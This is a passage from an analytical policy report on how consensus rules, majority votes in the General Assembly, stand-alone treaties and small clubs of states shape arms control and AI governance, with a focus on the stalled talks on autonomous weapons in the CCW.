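The Conference on Disarmament wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention but has not completed a treaty since. Its members negotiated a ban on nuclear tests until 1996, when India blocked the text. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

The Conference on Disarmament needs consensus even to agree on a programme of work. In 2009 it adopted a programme that included negotiations on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need, but Pakistan then prevented it from carrying the programme out. Pakistan feared that halting production would leave India with a permanent advantage. Depending on one's view of Pakistan's security, Pakistan either abused the veto or used it as intended, to protect a vital interest.

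Even the Russian Federation, which defends consensus, concedes that a lack of progress on the conference's programme of work has long hampered it. Russia opposes adding military AI to the agenda, which it says would make things worse.

The conference had the same rule when it succeeded in 1992 and during the thirty years of deadlock that followed, so the rule alone cannot explain the difference. The disagreements between the important states changed in both size and subject. But the rule let one determined member stop a negotiation that nearly all the others were prepared to begin. Those others have not begun it anywhere else either, perhaps because a treaty on fissile material without Pakistan would be worth much less to them.

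The UN climate talks work by consensus because their members never agreed on how to vote. The 1992 framework convention requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia opposed Rule 42, the voting rule in the draft rules. Since 1995 the parties have applied the draft rules, except for Rule 42, at each annual conference. A minority can therefore keep its veto by blocking the voting rule. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico unsuccessfully proposed an amendment to allow votes as a last resort.

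The result has been slow progress rather than deadlock. In Copenhagen in 2009, a few states refused to accept a deal that the major emitters had worked out, so the conference only "took note" of it. Six years later, the parties adopted the Paris Agreement by consensus. It covers almost every country, but each sets its own target for cutting emissions. At Glasgow in 2021, India objected in the closing minutes to a promise to phase out coal power, and the parties changed it to "phase down".

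Some chairs have tried to interpret consensus more loosely. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, the conference's Mexican president declared a package of decisions adopted despite Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. Most delegations applauded. Two years later in Doha, the president overruled Russia in a similar way. At the next session, in June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine blocked the agenda of one of the main negotiating bodies for the full two weeks.

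A chair in Geneva who considered overruling Russia would have to expect something similar. Bolivia had little power to disrupt the process afterwards.

### Would a vote strengthen the text?

The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 by vote, after a few objectors had blocked consensus on each. These well-known cases do not support the third premise, because voting did not make the texts stronger. Negotiators had written both texts for a consensus forum, and the concessions they had offered to win over the objectors stayed in.

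States in the Assembly also bargain before they vote. India thanked the sponsors in 2025, which suggests that they had adjusted their resolution to win its support, although the resolution could have passed without India. Sponsors want large majorities, particularly ones that include states with significant armed forces. The hosts of the AI summits also adjust their texts to win support, although they can publish a declaration without anyone's agreement.

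The best reply is that states write differently if they know from the start that they can vote. In the five-state example, consensus limits the text to a strictness of 0.2, while majority rule leads to 0.7 because negotiators no longer need the most reluctant state's agreement. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons fits this prediction. Its negotiators could vote, and they wrote a complete ban with no concessions to the nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined.

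Replacing the consensus rule would probably produce a stronger text on autonomous weapons if the text's supporters were willing to proceed without the states that object. If they weakened the text to keep India, South Korea or the United States involved, much of the advantage would disappear.

### Evidence from thirty organisations

Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, drew a stratified random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, which reduces the risk of choosing cases selectively. They counted the decisions that each organisation's main body took every year from 1980 to 2011.

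The researchers compared each organisation's output with its own past output. Raw totals would have been misleading, because the EU takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission takes about a dozen. The short-term index compares a year's output with that of the previous three years, and the long-term index compares it with the average for all earlier years.

They then scored how far member states had given up their individual vetoes. Political scientists call this "pooling". Consensus and unanimity receive the lowest scores and simple majority voting the highest. The analysis controls for lasting differences between organisations and for changes in their membership, staff and policy areas. It also controls for disagreement among members, measured by how differently they vote in the General Assembly.

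More pooling was associated with more decisions in the long run. An increase in the pooling score from 0.12 (the bottom quarter of the sample) to 0.37 (the top quarter) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. For comparison, a rise of 0.04 in the EU's index from 2010 to 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty had extended majority voting, meant about 120 more decisions. The level of pooling had no statistically significant effect on the short-term index.

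The more detailed results are less encouraging for reform of the CCW. Extending majority voting raised short-term output in organisations that already used it often, such as the African Union in 2004. In organisations dominated by consensus, such as the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991, the estimated effect was negative. Based on the published coefficients, the effect becomes positive only above a pooling score of about 0.36, and most organisations in the sample scored below that.

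Sommerer and colleagues also found no long-term benefit from pooling where states had delegated no authority to an independent body. The CCW has only a small support unit.

The researchers also found that giving observers such as campaigners, experts and businesses more access was associated with higher long-term output where pooling was high, but with lower output where states kept their vetoes. They suggest that a single state can block whatever observers contribute. In the CCW, Russia has even used observers' presence as a reason to block.

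The study is limited as a guide to AI forums because it counts decisions without measuring their strength. Ten mild resolutions count for more than one strict treaty, so a forum could move to majority voting and adopt far more texts without having any more effect. The scores also reflect formal rules, while the CCW's veto comes mainly from practice. Governments that trust one another may also be more willing to give up their vetoes, so trust could explain both the majority voting and the extra decisions.

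The sample consists of established organisations with their own bureaucracies, and most of these organisations deal with matters such as trade, health or regional cooperation. Their members meet repeatedly on many subjects, so a state that loses one vote may win the next. A state that loses a vote on autonomous weapons has no obvious way to make up the loss within the CCW.

### Evidence from the laboratory

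Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers assign the rule to the players. In a 2013 study, the economists Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg had groups of three bargain over how to divide a sum of money, under either majority rule or unanimity. Players turned down more offers under unanimity, so agreement took longer, and delay cost them money. This supports the claim that a veto encourages people to hold out.

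However, dividing a fixed sum is rather different from making rules for a common problem. In a public-good game, each player decides how much to keep and how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. All the players do best if everybody pays, but each is tempted to let the others do it.

In a study published in 2014, Astrid Dannenberg, Andreas Lange and Bodo Sturm used such a game to study coalitions. When joining a coalition meant paying the best amount for the group, few players joined. Cooperation improved substantially when each member proposed a minimum payment and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. The players did better with what was in effect a lowest-common-denominator rule than with a stricter agreement that most of them avoided.

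That experiment is evidence against the assumption that the strictest text achieves the most, although it did not directly compare unanimity with majority rule. People who fear that others will exploit them may be more likely to take part under a rule that lets each member limit its commitment.

Neither result applies easily to negotiations over autonomous weapons. The players bargained over small sums of money, and no one could gain a military advantage by secretly breaking the agreement. They knew what each outcome was worth, whereas governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons will make wars more or less deadly for civilians. The players also had to accept the rule the experimenters chose, while governments that dislike the rule in one forum can take the subject to another.

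## Majority votes and treaties without the objectors

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have two ways around a veto in the CCW. They can take a text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or they can negotiate a treaty among willing states and invite the others to join later. Governments have tried both with other weapons since the 1990s. Neither method binds a state that refuses the rules, so the effect of either depends heavily on what the objectors do afterwards.

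### Two treaties that the General Assembly rescued

The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, a few weeks after India blocked it in Geneva. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it, and five states abstained.

One of India's main objections was to the clause on entry into force, which makes the treaty binding only once 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, have ratified it. The Assembly adopted the text with this clause. India therefore lost its veto over the wording, but any of the 44 states could still prevent the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

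The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Even so, nuclear tests became rare. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017, but no other state carried out a nuclear explosion between the vote and the end of 2025. The treaty is only part of the reason, because the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom had stopped testing before the negotiations began. It did produce a network of monitoring stations that makes a test hard to hide, and the network operates even though the treaty is not in force.

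The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in April 2013. The treaty needed ratification by any fifty states to enter into force, which it did in December 2014, and it now has more than 115 parties. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020. The United States, which accounts for about two fifths of the world's exports of major weapons, signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it. Russia and India have stayed out.

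Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must refuse an export if they see an "overriding" risk that the buyer will use the weapons for serious violations of international law. Many delegations had wanted a lower threshold. Each government assesses the risk itself, and the United Kingdom and France, both parties, kept supplying Saudi Arabia with weapons during its war in Yemen.

These two cases suggest that the entry-into-force clause matters at least as much as the vote. A text written for a consensus forum may require ratification by states likely to refuse, and a vote in the Assembly does not remove that requirement unless the sponsors reopen the text.

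Moving to a vote can be quick. UN News' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) describes a declaration that governments had expected to approve by consensus on 25 September. The United States and a few others objected, and the Assembly adopted it 17 days later by 153 votes to 3.

### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

The Assembly's disarmament committee votes on a resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly normally confirms the result weeks later. Support in the committee has hardly changed since the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, although the sponsors have asked for more each year.

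| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' and others' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW complete its elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The committee figures for the first two years come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The latest vote took place on 29 October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). In the full Assembly, the first three resolutions received 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour.

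The countries opposing the resolutions have changed more than the vote totals show. India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second and supported the third. The United States does not appear among the opponents or abstainers that Human Rights Watch listed for 2023 and 2024, but it voted against in 2025 and 2026, as did Israel. China abstained in each of the first three years.

Russia has voted against every time. In 2023 it said the sponsors were seeking to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The complaint was odd because the Assembly voted by majority in both 2025 and 2026 to ask the CCW to act. In effect, 163 states voted to return the question to a forum where one of the five opponents could block it, and Russia blocked it about three weeks later.

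The sponsors also asked for negotiations on "an instrument" rather than a treaty, the same vague noun that ended up in the CCW mandate. They did not need the softer word to win the vote, but they may have wanted the largest possible majority or feared that a firmer text would look like an attempt to leave the CCW.

### Votes on other uses of AI

Governments agree less about AI in nuclear command systems. In 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of these systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the demand: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost none of the governments that voted in favour had such systems.

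A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 votes to 5. Its main practical result was three days of talks in Geneva in 2026. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier but voted against this one, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

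On civilian AI, the Assembly created the UN's scientific panel without a vote in August 2025. The United States then objected to appointing the panel's forty members, but the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

A vote in November 2026 was much closer. The Assembly's economic committee, which usually works by consensus, approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI, and the United States and the European Union both objected. Abstentions do not count towards the majority, so the draft passed with the support of about 41% of UN members. Such a majority can evidently leave out most of the countries where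 the leading AI companies are based.

### What a majority can bind

The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN itself. It controls the budget, creates UN bodies and appoints their members. Its vote on the scientific panel therefore took effect despite the American objection. The panel required nothing from the United States except its share of the UN budget. But the Assembly can only make recommendations about how states use weapons.

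Repeated resolutions sometimes influence customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions can be evidence of such a belief, but found that those condemning nuclear weapons fell short because many states had voted against them or abstained. On that reasoning, a vote of 163 to 5 is stronger evidence than the votes on nuclear weapons were. But the objectors include two of the most important military powers, and under the usual doctrine, a state that persistently objects while a customary rule is forming is not bound by it.

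The Assembly's more useful power is to convene a negotiating conference that decides by vote, as it did in December 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons. A similar conference on autonomous weapons would be open to every UN member, including the United States and Russia, which could argue for a weaker text but could not block its adoption.

An intermediate option is to stay within the CCW and use Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the necessary majority at 65 and says the conference would be open to all states. Seventy parties said in September that they were ready to negotiate, so on paper the supporters have enough votes.

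Article 8 does not settle whether adopting a protocol requires consensus, so Russia might be unable to prevent such a conference from starting but still able to block a protocol at the end. By then, though, supporters would have a complete draft treaty that they could take to the General Assembly, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty. Some of the seventy states might also refuse to use Article 8 against Russian and American opposition, since they had offered to negotiate before either country blocked the mandate.

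### Treaties that began without the major powers

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions both followed failures in the CCW. In 1996 the parties tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, got neither, and declined to sign. When the treaty opened for signature, 122 states signed in the first two days.

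Norway followed this model after CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. States that rejected this aim had little reason to attend, which made the talks much easier. During the Dublin talks in May 2008, the British government decided to give up its remaining cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted the treaty.

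In July 2017, states at the conference the Assembly had convened adopted the nuclear ban treaty by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against.

| Treaty | Parties | Major military powers outside | What the parties gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | About 160 | China, India, Russia, United States | More than 55 million stockpiled mines |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Just over 110 | China, India, Russia, United States | About 1.5 million stockpiled munitions |
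| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | 74 by October 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states | No warheads |

The first two treaties had depth in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they required states to destroy weapons they had bought and might have used. The nuclear ban is closer to an agreement among countries that had nothing to give up. It may have helped persuade some banks and pension funds to avoid companies that make nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of it.

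### Effects on states that never joined

Campaigners hoped a ban would stigmatize landmines so that even governments outside the treaty would hesitate to use or sell them. There is decent evidence that this happened for about twenty years. More than fifty states had once produced antipersonnel mines, but by the 2020s only about a dozen still did or kept the right to. Open trade nearly stopped, partly because China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States had announced export restrictions. Between the signing of the treaty and the end of 2024, the only recorded American use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

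Some of this restraint began before the treaty. The United States had suspended exports in 1992, and richer armies had other weapons that served much of the same purpose. The campaign and the treaty developed together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

The number of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but was above 6,000 in 2024. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them heavily. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the ban.

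The stigma on cluster munitions was weaker. Campaigners have found no case of a state using them while party to the treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016, saying the political environment made it difficult to get sales approved. But Syria and Russia used cluster munitions extensively, Ukraine used them too, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine from its own stocks.

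Both treaties changed their members' conduct a great deal and non-members' conduct somewhat. They seem to have influenced non-members most when those states were not fighting a major war and could do without the weapon.

### Withdrawals since 2025

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia and argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was using freely. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty during the war, though several other parties say the treaty does not permit suspension.

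Five withdrawals leave the landmine treaty with about 160 parties, and in late 2025 the Assembly still supported it by 159 votes to 1, though 19 states abstained. But these departures matter disproportionately. A country gives up little by accepting a ban while it feels safe. Governments that expect to fight a state outside the treaty have a strong reason to leave, and their restraint would have made the most difference.

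The same governments have been cautious about autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine abstained on the Assembly's 2024 resolution, as did Romania. Poland abstained again in 2025. ThePrint describes the landmine withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the Geneva talks. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore have trouble attracting the European states that feel most exposed, even though they usually support international humanitarian law.

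### How similar are autonomous weapons?

The ICRC (2026) cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that states can ban unacceptable weapons, and the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that they can do it early. Whether autonomous weapons would follow the same course depends on who has them, how well people can recognise them and how anyone would check compliance.

Landmines are cheap and simple, and nearly every army had them, so a treaty could achieve a lot without the United States or Russia. Advanced autonomous weapons are concentrated in fewer countries, and most of the leading developers are reluctant to accept a treaty. Russia and the United States oppose one, and Human Rights Watch named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors that had either opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained. A ban without these seven countries would have the same problem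 as the complete ban in the worked example with unequal shares of capability.

This could change as the technology spreads. Small drones are cheap, and software that lets them find their own targets can be copied. A treaty might then matter more for discouraging a hundred other governments from buying such weapons than for what it stops today. It might also affect the objectors indirectly, if members refused to sell them components.

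The position of the United Kingdom, France and Germany seems to matter more than the total number of supporters. All three have advanced weapons industries and joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Without them, a treaty on autonomous weapons would look more like the nuclear ban.

Recognizing the weapon is a harder problem. A photograph is enough to identify a landmine, but a drone that selects its own target may look exactly like one that a pilot controls, and the same aircraft may be able to do both. When a drone kills a civilian, observers cannot easily tell whether the cause was autonomy, bad intelligence or a human decision. Campaigners against landmines, by contrast, built the stigma on clear evidence that the weapon itself maimed farmers and children years after a war.

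Supporters of a treaty can point to public opinion. A poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 94% of British respondents favoured a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, according to Løvold. The poll is weak evidence of how firmly people hold this view, since respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and "control" could mean many things. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots wants, would probably be easier to explain and to stigmatise than rules on autonomy in general. But it would also forbid one of the uses that armies fighting a large infantry war may value most.

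The ICRC itself warns that the risks of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once the weapons are widely deployed. Stop Killer Robots says they are already reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. If so, it is at least partly too late for a purely preventive ban like the one on blinding lasers.

Compliance with the landmine treaty is fairly easy to observe. Members report their stocks, destroy them and often invite witnesses, and mines in the ground are evidence of use. An inspector who examined a drone's software would learn only what was installed that day, because its owner could change it afterwards. Records of each attack could help if the weapon stored them and the government agreed to share them. The expert group's earlier drafts required traceability, but its final report does not.

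A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate either, and many armies follow rules because their own lawyers and officers insist on it. But weak verification makes it harder to persuade rivals of Russia and the United States to join a treaty that those two countries have not joined, because the rivals would have to give up a weapon without being able to check whether even the other members had done so.

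### Calls for a process outside the CCW

Calls to move negotiations out of the CCW predate the failure of November 2026. After the 2021 review conference, the campaigning group UNA-UK said that an external process was now likely and looked like the only way forward. It pointed out that Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister had both called for new law. Five years later, their governments were still negotiating in the CCW, so new predictions of this kind warrant some caution.

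The latest calls began just before the conference. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross, in a radio interview on 14 November, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties of 1997 and 2008. A week later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark asked frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to look elsewhere.

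These appeals come from humanitarian organisations and campaigners. The Ottawa process started when a foreign minister set a date, and the cluster munitions process started when a government offered to host it. Belgium came closer than most governments to a warning in October, when it said that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW, but this was not an offer to lead a process.

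Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, thinks that committed states are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it remains blocked, but that whether they do will depend on political will and the results of the 2027–2028 talks (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). If he is right, the new mandate gives these states a reason to wait two years, which would make it a good deal for Russia, which gave up very little to get it.

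### The case for staying

India and South Korea are among the governments that have warned against leaving the CCW. They fear fragmentation, in which different groups of states follow different rules for the same weapon. In a coalition operation, for example, officers from a state that had joined a new treaty would need to know whether they could share targets with an ally whose drones the treaty prohibited. The cluster munitions treaty deals with this by letting members take part in joint operations with non-members, a compromise that some campaigners disliked.

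A separate treaty could also weaken the claim that existing law restricts autonomous weapons. If supporters say that a new ban is necessary, a state that has not joined may argue that whatever the treaty bans was previously lawful. Drafters can reduce this risk, for example by stating which provisions only repeat existing obligations.

Talks outside the CCW would also stretch small foreign ministries, which would have to send diplomats to two sets of meetings. Supporters could leave the CCW, but they would then have less influence over the instrument it is supposed to write by 2028, and the objectors might use that instrument to compete with a stricter treaty. The military powers tried something similar in 2011 with their weaker protocol on cluster munitions, and supporters of the ban had to attend the talks to stop it.

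These arguments are stronger against a treaty that only small states would join than against one that included a few important military powers. They also hold only if delay does little harm, which is doubtful for a weapon that armies are already adopting. A government that by 2030 has spent ten years building autonomous drones into its defence plans will find a ban harder to accept then than in 2027.

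A shortage of willing states probably isn't holding back a separate process. Seventy-six were ready in September to negotiate on the expert group's text, while the cluster munitions process began with only forty-six. But those forty-six included the United Kingdom, France and Germany, which in 2026 were still seeking a mandate everyone could accept.

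## Whether small clubs of states do better

Governments that cannot outvote Russia or the United States in the CCW, and doubt the value of a treaty without them, can also try to make rules in a smaller group. A group of seven states has fewer possible objectors than a group of 128, and a small group can choose its members.

A minilateral club is a small group of states, chosen for capability or shared aims, that makes rules among its members. Members of an alliance promise to help one another against an outside threat, although some clubs are also formed with a rival in mind. A club also differs from an open treaty, which any state can join if it accepts the terms. The landmine ban, for example, began with a fairly small group of governments, but they could not turn away a country that wanted to sign.

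### The smallest group that can solve a problem

The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularised it. In his 2009 Foreign Policy essay *Minilateralism*, Naím wrote that trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree was a "fool's errand". He wanted to invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on each problem.

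He called this the magic number. For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. For trade it was also about 20, since the G20 accounted for 85% of the world economy. He put it at 21 for nuclear proliferation and about a dozen for African poverty.

Naím overstated the failure of large negotiations. He wrote that no large number of countries had agreed to a major accord on a pressing issue in more than a decade, but 107 states had adopted the ban on cluster munitions a year earlier. He also counted the countries that matter to a problem without showing that they agree. In a 2013 article on the Carnegie Endowment's site, the climate group had shrunk from twenty countries to the ten largest polluters. Either group would include the United States and China, so halving the number would not remove the hardest disagreement.

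### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Even countries that agree about a problem may prefer to let others solve it, which economists call free-riding. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In both of his models, when many countries shared a resource, these treaties achieved little more than the countries would have achieved alone. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, added that the greater the total gain from cooperation, the fewer countries a treaty can keep as members.

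A numerical version of his 1998 model explains this odd result. Suppose each of 100 countries can take a precaution. A country that takes it loses 10 units, and every country, including that one, gains 4. No country would act alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 4. If three countries act together, each gains 12 and loses 10, so it ends up 2 ahead. If one of the three then left, the other two would each lose 10 to gain 8, so they would stop too. The country that left would lose its net gain of 2, so it stays.

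In a coalition of four, each member has a net gain of 6, but a member that leaves gains 12 without taking the precaution. The other three keep taking it because each still has a net gain of 2. The coalition therefore settles at three members, although each of the 100 countries would have a net gain of 390 if all of them took the precaution.

Suppose the benefit is only 0.11. A coalition then needs 91 members to cover its costs, and if any member leaves, the rest can no longer cover theirs. Participation is nearly universal, but even full cooperation would leave each country only 1 better off than no cooperation. In general, the stable number of members is the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each country, rounded up.

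A large group could threaten to abandon its treaty for good if anyone left. Barrett thought such threats were not credible, because the remaining members would harm themselves by carrying them out and would prefer to renegotiate. He also thought that Downs and colleagues had conflated members breaking a treaty with states never joining it. In his model, a punishment that deters states from staying out also deters members from cheating.

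The exact number three depends on the model used. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds trade to the basic model and finds that stable coalitions may be much larger, but a larger coalition does not necessarily cut total emissions further.

Barrett's model suits some AI risks better than others. If testing AI models prevents an engineered pandemic, every country benefits, including those that test nothing. With autonomous weapons, a state that stays out of an agreement may also gain an advantage over rivals that show restraint, so it has a stronger incentive to stay out than in Barrett's model.

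### Making outsiders pay

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, accepted Barrett's result, which he called the "small coalition paradox", and looked for a way around it. He argued that a successful club needs a good that members can share and an arrangement that leaves each member better off after paying its dues. It must also be able to exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and no member should want to leave.

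In William Nordhaus's proposed climate club, each member sets a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or any other method. Members then charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out of the club expensive, so it doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

Nordhaus tested this with a model of the world economy divided into 15 regions. He combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, he looked for a coalition that no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. He found one in all but six cases.

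One of his examples concerns the United States, with a carbon price of $25 and all the other high-income countries already in the club. The figures are in billions of dollars a year at 2011 prices.

| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Much of the gain from joining in the second row comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders.

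In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the coalition without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. When he started the model with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, it always collapsed without penalties. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of 2% or 3% were enough to bring in nearly every region, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises but the cost of staying out does not rise with it.

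In his figures, South Africa was the least enthusiastic region. It would ideally have chosen a price of $9 and, like the states in the worked example, would have accepted up to twice its ideal rather than no agreement. A consensus agreement among the 15 regions could therefore not have gone above $18, while the club could reach $25, which in this case was the full damage from a ton of emissions.

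The weakest assumption in Nordhaus's scheme is that outsiders do not retaliate. He wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation, which would require a broad agreement. In 2012 the European Union suspended its carbon charges on long-distance flights after China, India, the United States and others objected, so retaliation is a practical concern even for a large market. Nordhaus warned that his scheme could endanger the trading system, and he presented it as an extended example rather than a specific proposal.

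The failure at $100 matters most for military AI, because a moderate penalty would probably not persuade a government to give up a weapon it expects to need in a war.

### When a club can escape the limits of consensus

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a club should do better than a forum that needs everyone's agreement:

- Its members hold most of the relevant capability, for the reason the capability-weighted example gave.
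- They want similar things, so that even the least willing member accepts a fairly strict rule.
- They can deny outsiders a benefit that is worth having.
- No single member has a veto.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. The United States and China have most of the leading AI companies between them, but they disagree about a great deal. A club of like-minded governments without either of them would agree more easily but control much less of the technology.

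A club could withhold some of the benefits of AI, because advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to the most capable models all come from a few countries. But the governments of those countries, most importantly the United States, would have to want to use these benefits as an incentive for safety.

| Grouping | Who is in | How it decides | What members must do | Compared with wider forums |
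|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Seven states and the EU | Consensus | Promote a voluntary code for companies | More detailed than Bletchley |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Informal agreement | Nothing fixed; they test models together by choice | Technical work that wider forums do not do |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | 58 states by late 2024 | Open endorsement | Apply ten non-binding measures | More specific than the 2026 Geneva report on some points |
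| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Mostly European states, the EU and some others | Members may vote; in practice they seek consensus | Binding duties once it is in force, with a choice about companies | Stronger in law than any summit text |
| Pax Silica (2025) | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026 | No decision rule in its declaration | Nothing binding | Concerns supply chains rather than safety |
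| US–China talks (2024) | Two states | Both must agree | Nothing binding | One narrow pledge on nuclear weapons |

### Seven states, ten institutes and one American text

The G7 produced the most detailed early text. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley declaration, its members published eleven principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Both came out of talks the members had begun in Hiroshima that May. The code asks companies to test their models before and after release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Its list of risks includes help with chemical or biological weapons and models that copy themselves, neither of which the summit declarations mentioned until Seoul.

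The code is voluntary and places more demands on companies than on governments. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a system through which companies can report how they apply it. About twenty organisations had published reports by that April. This goes further than most summit commitments because outsiders can compare the reports, but nobody penalises a company that does not report.

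The G7 met the first two conditions reasonably well in 2023. Its members were home to most of the leading AI developers outside China, and their governments were all worried about advanced models. It failed the other two because it offered no benefit it could withhold from outsiders and each member had a veto. The leaders' statement on AI at their June 2025 summit in Canada was mainly about helping small companies and public services adopt it. The membership and the decision rule were the same as in 2023, but the American government had changed. A small consensus forum can evidently move quickly when its members agree, but it has little protection against an important member changing its mind.

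The network of AI safety institutes avoids this problem partly by not making rules. Its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, brought together institutes or equivalent offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since run joint tests, including tests of AI agents and of how models behave in different languages. An institute that dislikes a test can skip it without stopping the others from running it.

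The network cannot require a company to hand over a model or a government to act on a bad result. It has also followed its members' politics, dropping "safety" from its name in December 2025 to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work on shared testing methods continued and may be more useful than another declaration if governments later want to set common limits.

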